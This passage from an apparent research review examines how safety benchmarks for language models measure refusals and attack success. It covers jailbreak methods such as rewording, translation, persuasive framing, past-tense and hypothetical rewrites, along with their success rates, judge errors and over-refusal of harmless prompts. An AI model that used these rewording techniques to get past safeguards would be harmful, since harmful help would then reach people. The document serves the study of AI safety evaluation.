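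In the 27B model, refusals fell by 7.6 points, but harmful answers (last column) rose by only 0.4. There are two likely reasons. The refusal judge counted only explicit refusals, so a model could stop saying that it wouldn't help and still give only warnings or change the subject. The synonym could also have made the request milder, so that a harmless answer was appropriate. In either case, a benchmark that counted only explicit refusals would greatly overstate the loss of safety.

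The meaning checks suggest that much of the apparent effect of wording comes from replacements that made the request milder. GPT-6 Luna, which did not help write the synonyms, accepted only 58% of the replacements in harmful prompts as the same request. On those, refusals fell by 1 to 11 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, a more permissive judge, accepted 71%, and refusals fell by 1 to 10 points on the replacements that both judges accepted. No human annotators checked the meaning.

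For about a quarter of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, Zhang and colleagues could find no synonym without harmful associations, usually because the influential word named the harm itself. In such cases it makes little sense to ask whether a model is reacting to the word or to the harm.

Golchin and Wetter counted harmful answers, not missing refusals, so the small rise in harmful answers doesn't explain away their results. Changing a whole request and its setting evidently affects a model in a way that changing one word doesn't.

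### How the keyword view can answer

A defender of the keyword view can reply that removing one word leaves all the other cues in place. Golchin and Wetter's cues include phrases and context, and a typical AdvBench request contains several. Suppose that a model refuses only because of cues, and that each cue triggers a refusal independently with probability q. The formula for repeated attempts then gives its refusal rate on a prompt with k cues:

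1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.7 and three cues, the model refuses 97% of the time. Replacing one cue lowers this to 91%, replacing two lowers it to 70%, and replacing all three lowers it to zero. A 6-point fall after one replacement is therefore consistent with a model that reacts only to words. Small effects from single words can't refute the keyword view, and they provide little evidence about the effect of removing every cue.

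The same formula can account for much of Kwon's result. If a harmless XSTest prompt has one cue and Qwen refuses it 59% of the time, Qwen would refuse a prompt with four equally strong cues 97% of the time. It would also refuse the plain harmful prompts if they contained enough phrases that Kwon's list had missed.

This reply is much weaker for the leading models. If a single alarming word produces a refusal at most 2.8% of the time, as on XSTest, ten independent cues would produce a refusal only 25% of the time, and a prompt would need far more to reach the refusal rates seen on AdvBench. The defender could say that developers have trained their models to answer XSTest's prompts, and that newer harmless prompts are a better guide. On FalseReject, the highest refusal rate was 45%, and four independent cues of that strength would produce a refusal 91% of the time. But FalseReject's prompts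 may contain several cues each, in which case each cue is weaker than this calculation assumes.

The defender could also drop the assumption that cues act independently and say that models respond to combinations such as "without getting caught". But a model that answers a question about killing a Python process and refuses one about killing a person is already using context to interpret "killing". This defense has the same problem as Golchin and Wetter's broad definition of a cue.

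Another objection is that small open models may not represent the systems people use. Kwon's models have fewer than 2 billion parameters and those of Zhang and colleagues have at most 27 billion, though Golchin and Wetter tested some of the leading commercial models. The objection is fair, but it doesn't favour the keyword view. Kwon's Qwen model refused far more of XSTest than the leading models do, so results from small models may well overstate how much large ones rely on alarming words.

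Researchers could use word replacement on commercial models too, since it requires only a model's answers. Ideally, they would replace every cue in a real-world request, have people confirm that its purpose had stayed the same, and count harmful answers as well as refusals. They would also have to record which refusals came from a filter, since a filter could react strongly to keywords even if the model did not.

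## The view that one wording is too few to score a model

Safety scores can also be criticized for relying on one wording of each request when the benchmark's writers could have chosen another. If a model's answer depends on the wording, its score needs a margin of error that reflects this. Sending the same prompt a hundred times doesn't show how large that margin should be, because the wording never changes. The criticism applies whether models refuse because of keyword detection, gaps in training or recognition of harm.

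Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested this view with an experiment designed to separate the effect of wording from chance. Rewording barely changed the average results, but it changed which requests got unsafe answers.

### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues took 370 requests about physical harm, hacking, fraud and violence from HarmBench and AdvBench. They prepared four rewordings of each before testing any model, so every model received the same text. One was a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back. Another was a Chinese translation, and a third kept the English sentence but put its noun phrases into Chinese. For the fourth, they had the model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the request as an indirect or hypothetical question.

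They sent all 1,850 prompts to five models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the five, judged whether each answer was a refusal and, separately, whether it gave practically useful help with the harm. The paper uses "unsafe compliance" for the share of answers that gave such help, which is a one-attempt attack success rate (ASR).

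Across the five models, the average refusal rate ranged from 75% for the Chinese translations to 82% for the original wording, and the average ASR ranged from 8% to 13%. These changes are far smaller than those in Golchin and Wetter's experiment, for reasons explained in the next section.

For each model, the researchers compared each rewording with the original, for a total of 20 comparisons. They looked only at the requests whose outcome changed and tested whether more changed in one direction than in the other. After correcting for the number of tests, they found six significant effects, and in five of them the rewording made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o mini with Chinese translations, where 24 outcomes became unsafe and two became safe. The tests could easily have missed smaller effects, because in a typical comparison only about 26 of the 370 outcomes changed.

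Models look less safe when the results for different wordings are combined. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer. Each average is the mean of the five rates that Zhou and colleagues report for that model.

| Model | Original wording | Average of the five wordings | Worst single wording | At least one of the five wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
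| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the 370 requests drew a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. The share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one wording was higher than the unsafe rate for the worst single wording. The difference was 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 12.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and somewhere in between for the other models.

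An invented example with five mild requests shows how the averages can stay flat while different requests fail.

| Request | Original | Paraphrase | Translation | Hypothetical | Unsafe at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking into a cinema | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Dodging a bus fare | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| Faking a sick note | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
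| Returning a worn shirt as new | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | No |
| Jumping a queue | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | No |
| Share unsafe | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Each wording has an ASR of 20%, but someone who tried all four would get help with three of the five requests, a combined ASR of 60%. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that wording makes no difference. The averages would be the same if the model had helped with the cinema request in every wording and refused all the others, but the combined ASR would then be only 20%.

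Zhou and colleagues call the original wording an optimistic measure of safety. Their data support this for the combined figure but not for the average. For three of the five models, the original wording drew slightly more unsafe answers than the five wordings did on average. The models also rank in the same order by average as by original wording, whereas in the combined figure Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from third safest to last.

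### Whether the extra failures are chance

Five answers give a model five chances to fail, even if rewording the request has no effect. To check this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of all 370 requests five times each to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. The text of the answers varied even at temperature 0, and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed. But the judge's safety verdict never changed for either model, while rewording had produced new failures for 9.2% and 6.2% of the requests.

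Even with no failures in 370, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, well below the effect of rewording. The researchers didn't run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest gap. They also didn't repeat the rewordings, and answers to a sentence that mixes English and Chinese may vary more than answers to plain English.

Other models respond less consistently to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled the answers as refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1, where models choose their words much more randomly, the range was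 12.6% to 23.6%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' zero. Larsen counted any change of label, including a change from refusal to partial help, whereas Zhou and colleagues counted only new unsafe answers. When Larsen treated partial help as refusal, the share of prompts with changing labels, over all temperatures, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen's set also included requests for copyrighted text, which were by far the least stable, and the 370 requests don't cover that topic. Some of the changes came from the judge. For nine prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote exactly the same answer five times, but the judge didn't give all five the same label.

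Still, a result of zero for two models doesn't mean the rest would also be at zero. If the verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Pro turned from safe to unsafe on 5% of requests by chance, that would account for more than a third of its 13.0%.

### A count that can only grow

The share of requests that fail in at least one wording can only rise or stay the same as researchers add wordings. It is in effect an ASR that allows several attempts, each with a different wording. Zhou and colleagues point out that the 95% confidence interval for the gap between this share and the share for the worst single wording excludes zero for every model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gap can never be negative, so an interval above zero shows little more than that some requests failed in other wordings but not in the worst one.

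They also argue that the combined figures are too low to come from repeated draws. If a model's failures in the five wordings were independent, with rates p₁ to p₅, the share of requests with at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

This gives between 26% and 58%, depending on the model, whereas the observed range is 12% to 28%. So failures concentrate on certain requests, and the content of a request still matters a great deal. But only the repetition test addresses chance. This comparison does little to rule it out, because failures across repeated answers to one unchanged wording would also concentrate on borderline requests.

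The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. Beyer and colleagues warn that any method with many attempts gives the judge more chances to call a safe answer harmful. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, and it sees five answers per request, it will wrongly flag about 4.9% of the requests that the model handled safely. That error rate is nearly as large as the smallest effect in Zhou and colleagues' study.

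Their judge agreed closely with a person who labelled 185 answers, and almost as closely in Chinese as in English. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on the safety of 95.2% of 250 answers. But one judge flagged 21 of these answers as unsafe and the other flagged 19, and the agreement rate implies that both flagged only 14 of the same answers. The new failures are probably real for the two models in the repetition test, but their exact number depends on the judge.

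A limit on answer length could also have created differences between wordings. Zhou and colleagues cut every answer off at 256 tokens (roughly 200 English words) and note that this may hide harmful content that comes later. An answer that gives the harmful content early would then count as unsafe, while a wordier answer to the same request would not. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese than in the original wording (59% against 71%), yet its ASR also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. At least a third of its answers to the Chinese requests were neither refusals nor unsafe, and some of these may have been incomplete.

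The range of wordings is also narrow, since three of the four rewordings share one machine-translation pipeline. Their failures probably overlap as a result, so a more varied list might reveal more. The indirect questions, which didn't use the pipeline, produced new failures on their own for 1.1% of requests with DeepSeek-V3 and 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the judge rated only 82.4% of the indirect questions as keeping the original purpose, compared with 92% to 94% of the other rewordings. Excluding the rewordings that changed the purpose lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined figure only from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changed purpose isn't the main explanation.

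Zhou and colleagues also reworded XSTest's 250 harmless prompts in the same ways and counted those that a model answered in the original wording but refused in another. The share was 6% for both GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3. The last two models had more new refusals of harmless prompts than new failures on harmful ones, though the comparison is rough because the two sets differ in subject. Rewording seems to change these models' decisions in both directions. This supports the claim that a single wording gives an imprecise score, but weakens the suggestion that it specifically hides danger.

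### SORRY-Bench's 20 changes

Xie and colleagues had already built systematic rewording into SORRY-Bench in 2024. They noted that every AdvBench prompt is a command, and that models may respond differently to questions. They therefore wrote all 440 of their own requests as commands and applied 20 changes to each, one at a time, which produced 8,800 more prompts. Six changes alter the writing style, five add a persuasion technique, four put the request into a code or cipher, and five translate it.

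They tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the share of original requests that four of these models fulfilled, and how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from that share.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | 30% | 35% | 18% | 67% |
| Question instead of command | +2 | −1 | −1 | −13 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +17 | +16 |
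| Appeal to logic | +60 | +43 | +67 | +13 |
| French | +2 | +8 | +8 | +7 |
| Malayalam | −4 | +26 | +55 | −58 |
| Morse code | −20 | −35 | −18 | −65 |

The models answered at temperature 0.7, and each figure comes from 440 answers, so differences of a point or two are too small to be meaningful. Many other differences are much larger. Persuasion raised fulfilment in nearly every case, often by more than 40 points, so Zhou and colleagues' finding that no wording is the most dangerous for every model holds only for their list of wordings. But a persuasive prompt also adds a reason to comply, such as a claim about the sender's authority, so it is debatable whether it is still the same request.

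Most of the models couldn't read the codes and replied with nonsense, which SORRY-Bench counts as refusal. This explains most of the falls, and probably Mistral's 58-point fall in Malayalam too. A plain average over the 20 changes is therefore hard to interpret. For Llama-3 70B, a 43-point rise under persuasion and a 35-point fall under Morse code average to a rise of 4 points, although persuasion made the model much more likely to comply and the fall occurred because it couldn't read Morse code.

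Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoSafe*, tested a more recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 403 of the requests and 19 of the changes. It fulfilled 17.1% of the requests in their original wording and an average of 25.4% across the changes. Persuasion was again the most effective kind of change. When the researchers added one line telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, the rate for the original wording fell to 13.2%, while the average for the reworded requests stayed at 25.4%. This trivial instruction widened the gap from about 8 percentage points to 12.

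A model can fulfill some benchmark requests without failing at safety. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) classed only 296 of 390 SORRY-Bench requests as clearly harmful. The other 94 had legitimate uses, broke only a policy or weren't harmful at all. A model that starts answering those after a rewording may be correcting an over-refusal.

### Consistency within clusters of paraphrases

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure inconsistency directly. They took 2,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones and generated five paraphrases of each, about 10,000 prompts in total. Because the prompts are harmless, the study concerns over-refusal and has no unsafe answers to count.

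For each prompt that a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that it had answered. They then computed a confusion index from how the refused prompt differed from these neighbours in the model's representations of their words, the probabilities it assigned to those words, and the overall predictability of each prompt. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but the confusion rate was 40.9% for Mistral 7B and 0.4% for Qwen3 8B.

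The contrast is smaller than it looks. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and the values varied little within each model, with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Mistral's average is just below the threshold, so a large minority of its prompts cross it, while almost none of Qwen's do. A threshold of 0.65 would have put most refused prompts from both models above the line. A large internal difference between two prompts could also mean that the model treated them as different requests, not that it was confused.

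A simpler measure is the share of requests that a model refuses in some wordings but not in others. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, this share was 15% to 18% for the GPT models, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure doesn't require a threshold or access to a model's internals, though it too tends to rise with the number of wordings.

### More wordings or more requests

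Testing every request in five wordings costs five times as much as testing it in one. Whether this is the best use of the money depends on the figure that a researcher wants. Suppose a benchmark has n requests and k randomly chosen wordings of each. Let B be the variance between requests in how often they draw an unsafe answer, and W the average variance between wordings of the same request. The standard error of the average ASR is then

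√(B/n + W/(nk))

Extra wordings shrink only the second term, while extra requests shrink both. With an ASR of 10% and B and W equal, 370 requests in one wording each give a standard error of 1.6 points. Adding four more wordings of each request lowers it to 1.2 points, but using the same number of prompts to test 1,850 different requests in one wording each lowers it to 0.7. One wording per request is therefore the efficient choice for estimating the average alone, provided the wordings are chosen at random.

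The existing sets don't meet that condition. If every prompt is a blunt English command, adding more like it won't remove any effect of that style on the score. And one wording per request, however chosen, can't show how many requests a model handles inconsistently or support an estimate of what a persistent user could get.

Testing several wordings doesn't replace testing varied requests, though. Barmina and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B on refusals in five areas, including weapons and self-harm. The trained model fulfilled practically none of the SORRY-Bench requests in any of the 20 wordings. But it refused only 17% of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, down from 59% before the training.

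Choices unrelated to the prompts can affect a score as much as wording does. Beyer and colleagues ran the same automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable technical settings, and the ASR varied between 71% and 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 24% for particular models. An error bar that accounts only for the number of prompts omits these effects.

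They concede that small prompt sets are often good enough. Attacks can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack works if its effect is large, such as an 80-point change. Smaller differences, like the 3 to 13 points between Zhou and colleagues' worst and combined figures, are not obvious with so few prompts.

### Average, spread and worst case

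Under this view, a safety score should come with a list of the wordings used and at least the average, spread and worst case of the attack success rate (ASR). For the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Zhou and colleagues tested, the average ASR was 10.2%. The ASR ranged from 6.5% to 14.9% across wordings, and refusal decisions were mixed on 38.6% of requests. The worst case was 27.8%, the share of requests that failed in at least one wording. The usual report would give only the 14.9% for the original wording.

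"Worst case" can also mean the rate for the worst single wording, which is 14.9% for this model. That figure applies to a user who rewords every request the same way, such as by translating it. The 27.8% applies to a user who tries all five wordings of each request and can tell which answer is useful. Evaluators should state which of the two figures they are reporting, along with the number of attempts per wording, the temperature, the judge, and the over-refusal rate for the same wordings.

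Zhou and colleagues suggest testing about three wordings. On average, one wording reveals 53% of the requests that fail in any of the five, two reveal 73% and three reveal 85%. Five reveal 100% by definition, because the total includes only requests that fail in at least one of those five. Adding a persuasive version would probably increase that total and lower all of these percentages, and the researchers say these figures describe only their own list.

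The average also depends on how much weight each wording gets. A plain average over SORRY-Bench's changes gives Morse code as much weight as an ordinary question, though hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in it. Researchers could get better weights by picking out the harmful requests in chat logs such as WildChat and counting how often people use each phrasing. The worst case needs no weights, but developers can train their models on a published list of wordings until it stops being a fair test. Beyer and colleagues propose releasing new held-out prompts at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and researchers could do the same with wordings.

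## Why studies of rewording report such different drops

Golchin and Wetter raised the mean attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench from about 4% to 88% by rewriting each request once. Zhou and colleagues reworded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in four ways, and the averages barely changed. Both studies appeared in 2026, and they have three models in common. The table pools Golchin and Wetter's results on AdvBench and HarmBench and compares them with Zhou and colleagues' results for their most similar rewording, an indirect or hypothetical question.

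| Model | Golchin and Wetter: original | Golchin and Wetter: rewritten | Zhou and colleagues: original | Zhou and colleagues: hypothetical question | Hypothetical questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 85.0% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.9% | 84.5% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 89.4% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 70.5% |

The refusal rates in the last column show that a stricter definition of harm or a tighter limit on answer length can explain only a small part of the gap. The models mostly refused the hypothetical questions but mostly answered the other set of rewordings. GPT-4o refused 87.6% of the hypothetical questions, so its ASR would have been only about 12% even if every answer it gave had been harmful. The same calculation gives about 15% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

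The results for the original wording also differ, by 15 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two studies used different selections of requests and different judges, and either could have caused this difference. But Zhou and colleagues' figures are higher for the original requests and lower for the reworded ones, so a judge that was stricter throughout can't explain both differences.

### What the rewordings changed

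Zhou and colleagues paraphrased each request by using Google Translate to translate it into a language distant from English, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back again. They accepted the first result whose text similarity to the original scored between 0.30 and 0.88, where 1 means identical, so a paraphrase could keep most of the original's words.

A translation program also isn't designed to make a request sound nicer. "Sneaking into a cinema" might come back as "slipping into a movie theatre", but is unlikely to become "seeing a film without a ticket". The Chinese translations express the same alarming ideas. The mixed version puts only the noun phrases into Chinese, so a verb like "steal" stays in English. Three of the four rewordings thus probably preserve most of the triggering cues, whereas Golchin and Wetter set out to remove them all.

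This roughly fits the keyword view, that models keep refusing when the cues survive and stop when they disappear. The mixed sentences are also a problem for the view that refusal training fails on unfamiliar phrasing. Few training examples can have looked like them, yet four of the five models refused them about as often as the originals, within 3.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused them 8.2 points less often, but its ASR also fell.

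The hypothetical questions are harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3 wrote them and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many alarming words it kept. They did find that it sometimes softened a request into an abstract question. Golchin and Wetter also used hypothetical framing, but they instructed their rewriter to keep every relevant detail while changing the words and the setting, so its prompts still called for a detailed answer.

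*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) raises a similar concern about attacks in general. HarmBench standardises the requests and the judge, but not which variant of an attack a researcher picks. The result for one version of "hypothetical framing" may therefore be a poor guide to the result for another.

A direct test would be to reword the same requests by both procedures and send all the reworded requests to the same models, with the same judge and settings. If the gap remained, the prompts would be the cause. Golchin and Wetter's experiment lacks versions that change only the words or only the setting, and adding them could then show which change mattered. Zhou and colleagues have released their prompts, code and labels, so part of the material for this test is already available.

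### Whether the request stayed the same

Zhou and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found larger effects because they didn't check that the rewordings kept the harmful purpose. Whether skipping this check inflates the attack success rate depends on what the judge compares the model's response with.

Suppose a researcher rewords 100 requests about sneaking into cinemas, and 20 turn into innocent questions about film history. The model answers those 20 harmlessly. Of the other 80, it refuses 60 and gives usable instructions for 20. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal gives an ASR of 40%. Counting only answers that fulfil the original request gives 20%. The rate among the 80 faithful rewordings is 25%, so including the 20 that lost their intent raises the first figure and lowers the second.

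Golchin and Wetter used the second method, as did Andriushchenko and Flammarion. If their judges were accurate, rewordings that lost the original request's harmful purpose made the reported ASRs too low. The criticism applies better to studies that count any response without a refusal as a success.

Zhou and colleagues also had their judge compare each rewording with its original. When they left out the unfaithful ones, the share of requests that failed in at least one wording fell only from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it didn't change for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. This recount is less informative about why the hypothetical questions had so little effect, because a question that has lost its harmful purpose will seldom draw a harmful answer. Such questions instead make the average look safer, but only slightly. The judge rated 82.4% of the hypothetical questions as faithful.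 If none of the others drew a harmful answer from GPT-4o, its ASR on the faithful ones would be 6.2% divided by 0.824, or 7.5%, which is still far below 85%.

All these checks rely on a model to judge whether the reworded request is still the same request. Zhou and colleagues used the same model to rate both intent and harm, which they acknowledge may be circular, and they note that there is no standard benchmark for intent preservation. Different models can also give different answers, as the two that checked Zhang and colleagues' single-word replacements did. Having several people compare a random sample of originals and rewordings would be a useful check for any of these studies.

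A rewording can also preserve the purpose of a request but get a less useful answer. A question about the past tends to get a general account of what people did, and readers must work out how an answer set in an invented world applies to the real one. Golchin and Wetter's scale counts an answer as a success even if it takes noticeable effort to apply, while Zhou and colleagues' judge checked for concrete steps, methods, code or other actionable detail. Some answers would probably count as successes in the first study and failures in the second.

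Nearly all the unsafe answers passed Golchin and Wetter's practicality test, so the test can't show how much less useful they were than a plain answer would have been. A graded score, like the one Souly and colleagues built for StrongREJECT, would be more informative. If answers to fictional rewrites averaged 0.3 for specificity and an unsafeguarded model's answers to direct requests averaged 0.8, the ASR alone would exaggerate how much help the rewrites obtained.

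### Who judges the answers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used three judges, and their results show how much the choice matters. With up to 20 past-tense attempts per request, the ASR for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 53% when judged by GPT-4, 25% by Llama-3 70B and 61% by a rule that searches for stock phrases. For R2D2, the figures were 98%, 56% and 79%.

Some of the difference arises because the judges are told to look for different things. GPT-4 is told to rate answers from 1 to 10, taking account of clarity, accuracy and level of detail. Llama-3 70B is told to check that an answer contains harmful content and specific details that address the request. A vague but objectionable answer could therefore pass one test and fail the other, even if both judges followed their instructions correctly. All three judges still found a rise for every model, ranging from 9 points for Llama-3 8B to 87 for GPT-4o.

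The phrase rule has a more basic fault: it misses any refusal in unexpected words. On direct requests, it gave GPT-4o mini an ASR of 34%, while the other two judges gave it 1%. The rule's figure for past-tense requests was 80%, so changing the tense appeared to raise the ASR by 46 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rise was 82 points. A poor judge can therefore understate a drop in safety as well as exaggerate it.

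Phrase matching can also undercount harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues tried a phrase-matching rule on their own data, and it labelled under 1% of the answers as unsafe, missing most of the harmful ones. It also missed most of the soft refusals, in which a model avoids helping without plainly saying so.

Language models are better at this, but their judgments agree more on refusals than on harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, sort more than seven million answers from 21 open models. The two judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful answers. On one set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

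The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by assistance. To see which judge was right, one of the researchers examined 50 cases of disagreement and agreed with Llama on 47 and Qwen on 41. These figures total 88, so the researcher must have agreed with both judges in at least 38 cases. That is possible if the judges disagreed about a finer distinction, such as whether a safe answer was a refusal. The check is therefore weak evidence of which judge is better at recognising harm.

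This matters for rewording because blunt requests mostly draw flat refusals, which are easy to classify. Reworded requests may draw more of the borderline answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that ASR comparisons can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between attacks, even if researchers standardise everything else. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

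measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests both before and after rewording (a = 10%), and the judge correctly flags 90% of those answers (t = 90%). If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the plain refusals given to the original requests (f = 1%), the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 9.9%. If it wrongly flags 15% of the vaguer harmless answers given to the reworded requests (f = 15%), the measured ASR is 22.5%. The measured ASR more than doubles, although the model gave as many harmful answers as before.

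The style of an answer can affect how a judge labels it, even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers in three styles. People had already labelled the answers, half of them as harmful. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four safety judges did on the answers rewritten as stories.

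| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, story | Harmless answers flagged, original style | Harmless answers flagged, story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so the smaller changes could be chance. The rise from 6 missed answers to 18 for HarmBench's judge is less likely to be. A study that used this judge on requests in an invented setting would probably underestimate the ASR. Golchin and Wetter instead used GPT-5.1 and told it to consider how somebody could adapt fictional content, which could lead to an overestimate.

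Language and the choice of criterion matter too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge GPT-4o mini's answers to two groups of queries, one about overt harms, such as violence and crime, and the other about advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

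For the English answers about overt harms, alpha was 0.90 on whether the model had refused but only 0.60 on whether the answer was safe. For the advice group, alpha on safety was −0.04, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74% of the time. This can happen when one verdict is much more common than the other, and it means that raw agreement can make a judge look much more reliable than it is. For example, if two judges each call a random 90% of answers safe, they will agree 82% of the time without considering the content.

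Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the answers into five languages. For overt harms, agreement on safety ranged from 0.61 in French to 0.42 in Telugu. Individual judges also changed their verdicts when the language changed, with an alpha for consistency across languages of 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.37 for Command-A. These numbers are rough because this group had only 56 queries. Still, a study of translated requests could find a change in ASR that comes from the judge rather than the tested model.

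The researchers also reworded the advice answers in ten ways, and the judges again changed some of their verdicts. This is less clearly a fault, because some versions endorsed a conclusion more strongly than others, and a judge might reasonably rate confident financial advice as less safe than tentative advice.

Zhou and colleagues handled the language problem more carefully than most. Their judge's agreement with a human labeller on harm, corrected for chance, was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 for the mixed prompts. Agreement was high enough that the judge's errors in Chinese probably don't explain why translation had so little effect, though the figures come from one labeller and a small sample.

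### How many attempts

The formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has the same chance of success, p, on each attempt. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results for past-tense requests to GPT-4o didn't fit these assumptions. If p were 57%, the success rate on the first attempt, only about one request in 20 million would fail on all 20 attempts, but 12 of the 100 did.

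GPT-4o's chance of answering seems to have varied widely between requests. If it had always refused those 12 and answered the other 88 equally readily, about 65% of the time, the ASR would have reached about 87% after four attempts and hardly risen further. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that the ASR often began to level off only after about ten attempts. Requests that seem to resist the attack may just need more attempts. A request with a 3% chance per attempt succeeds 46% of the time within 20 attempts and 95% of the time within 100. With 100 attempts, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached an ASR of 100% for GPT-4o on a different set of 50 AdvBench requests.

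Golchin and Wetter's repeated attempts show the same pattern. Their mean ASR on AdvBench was 87.5% after one rewrite, 93.8% after two and 96.5% after three. If every attempt had independently had the same 87.5% chance of success, the ASR would have been 98.4% after two rewrites and 99.8% after three. The actual rates were lower even though the rewriting model had access to its earlier failures and could improve on them, so the remaining requests were evidently harder.

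Two studies can look further apart than they are if they allow different numbers of attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's average ASR was 5.8% per wording. If each of 20 attempts independently had that chance of success, the ASR would be about 70%, closer to the 88% that the past tense reached with as many attempts. But the successful attacks were concentrated on certain requests, so the real figure would probably be much lower. The past tense also reached 57% on the first attempt, so repetition can't explain most of the difference between these studies.

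Repetition also magnifies disagreements between judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate after 20 attempts was 53% according to one judge and 25% according to the other. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, those rates would correspond to 3.7% and 1.4% per attempt. Requests aren't that uniform, but the calculation shows that judges that differ on only about one answer in 40 can produce a 28-point gap.

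A judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection of a success from many answers. Checking a judge on a random sample of single answers would miss most of this problem, because the result depends on the answers the judge flagged as harmful, and a random sample may contain few of them.

Even a real success may not be repeatable. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Hughes and others in which about a fifth of successful jailbreaks failed when the researchers sent the same prompt again. An ASR measured over many attempts describes what a persistent person could eventually obtain, if they can also recognise the useful answer.

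### Answer length and the choice of models

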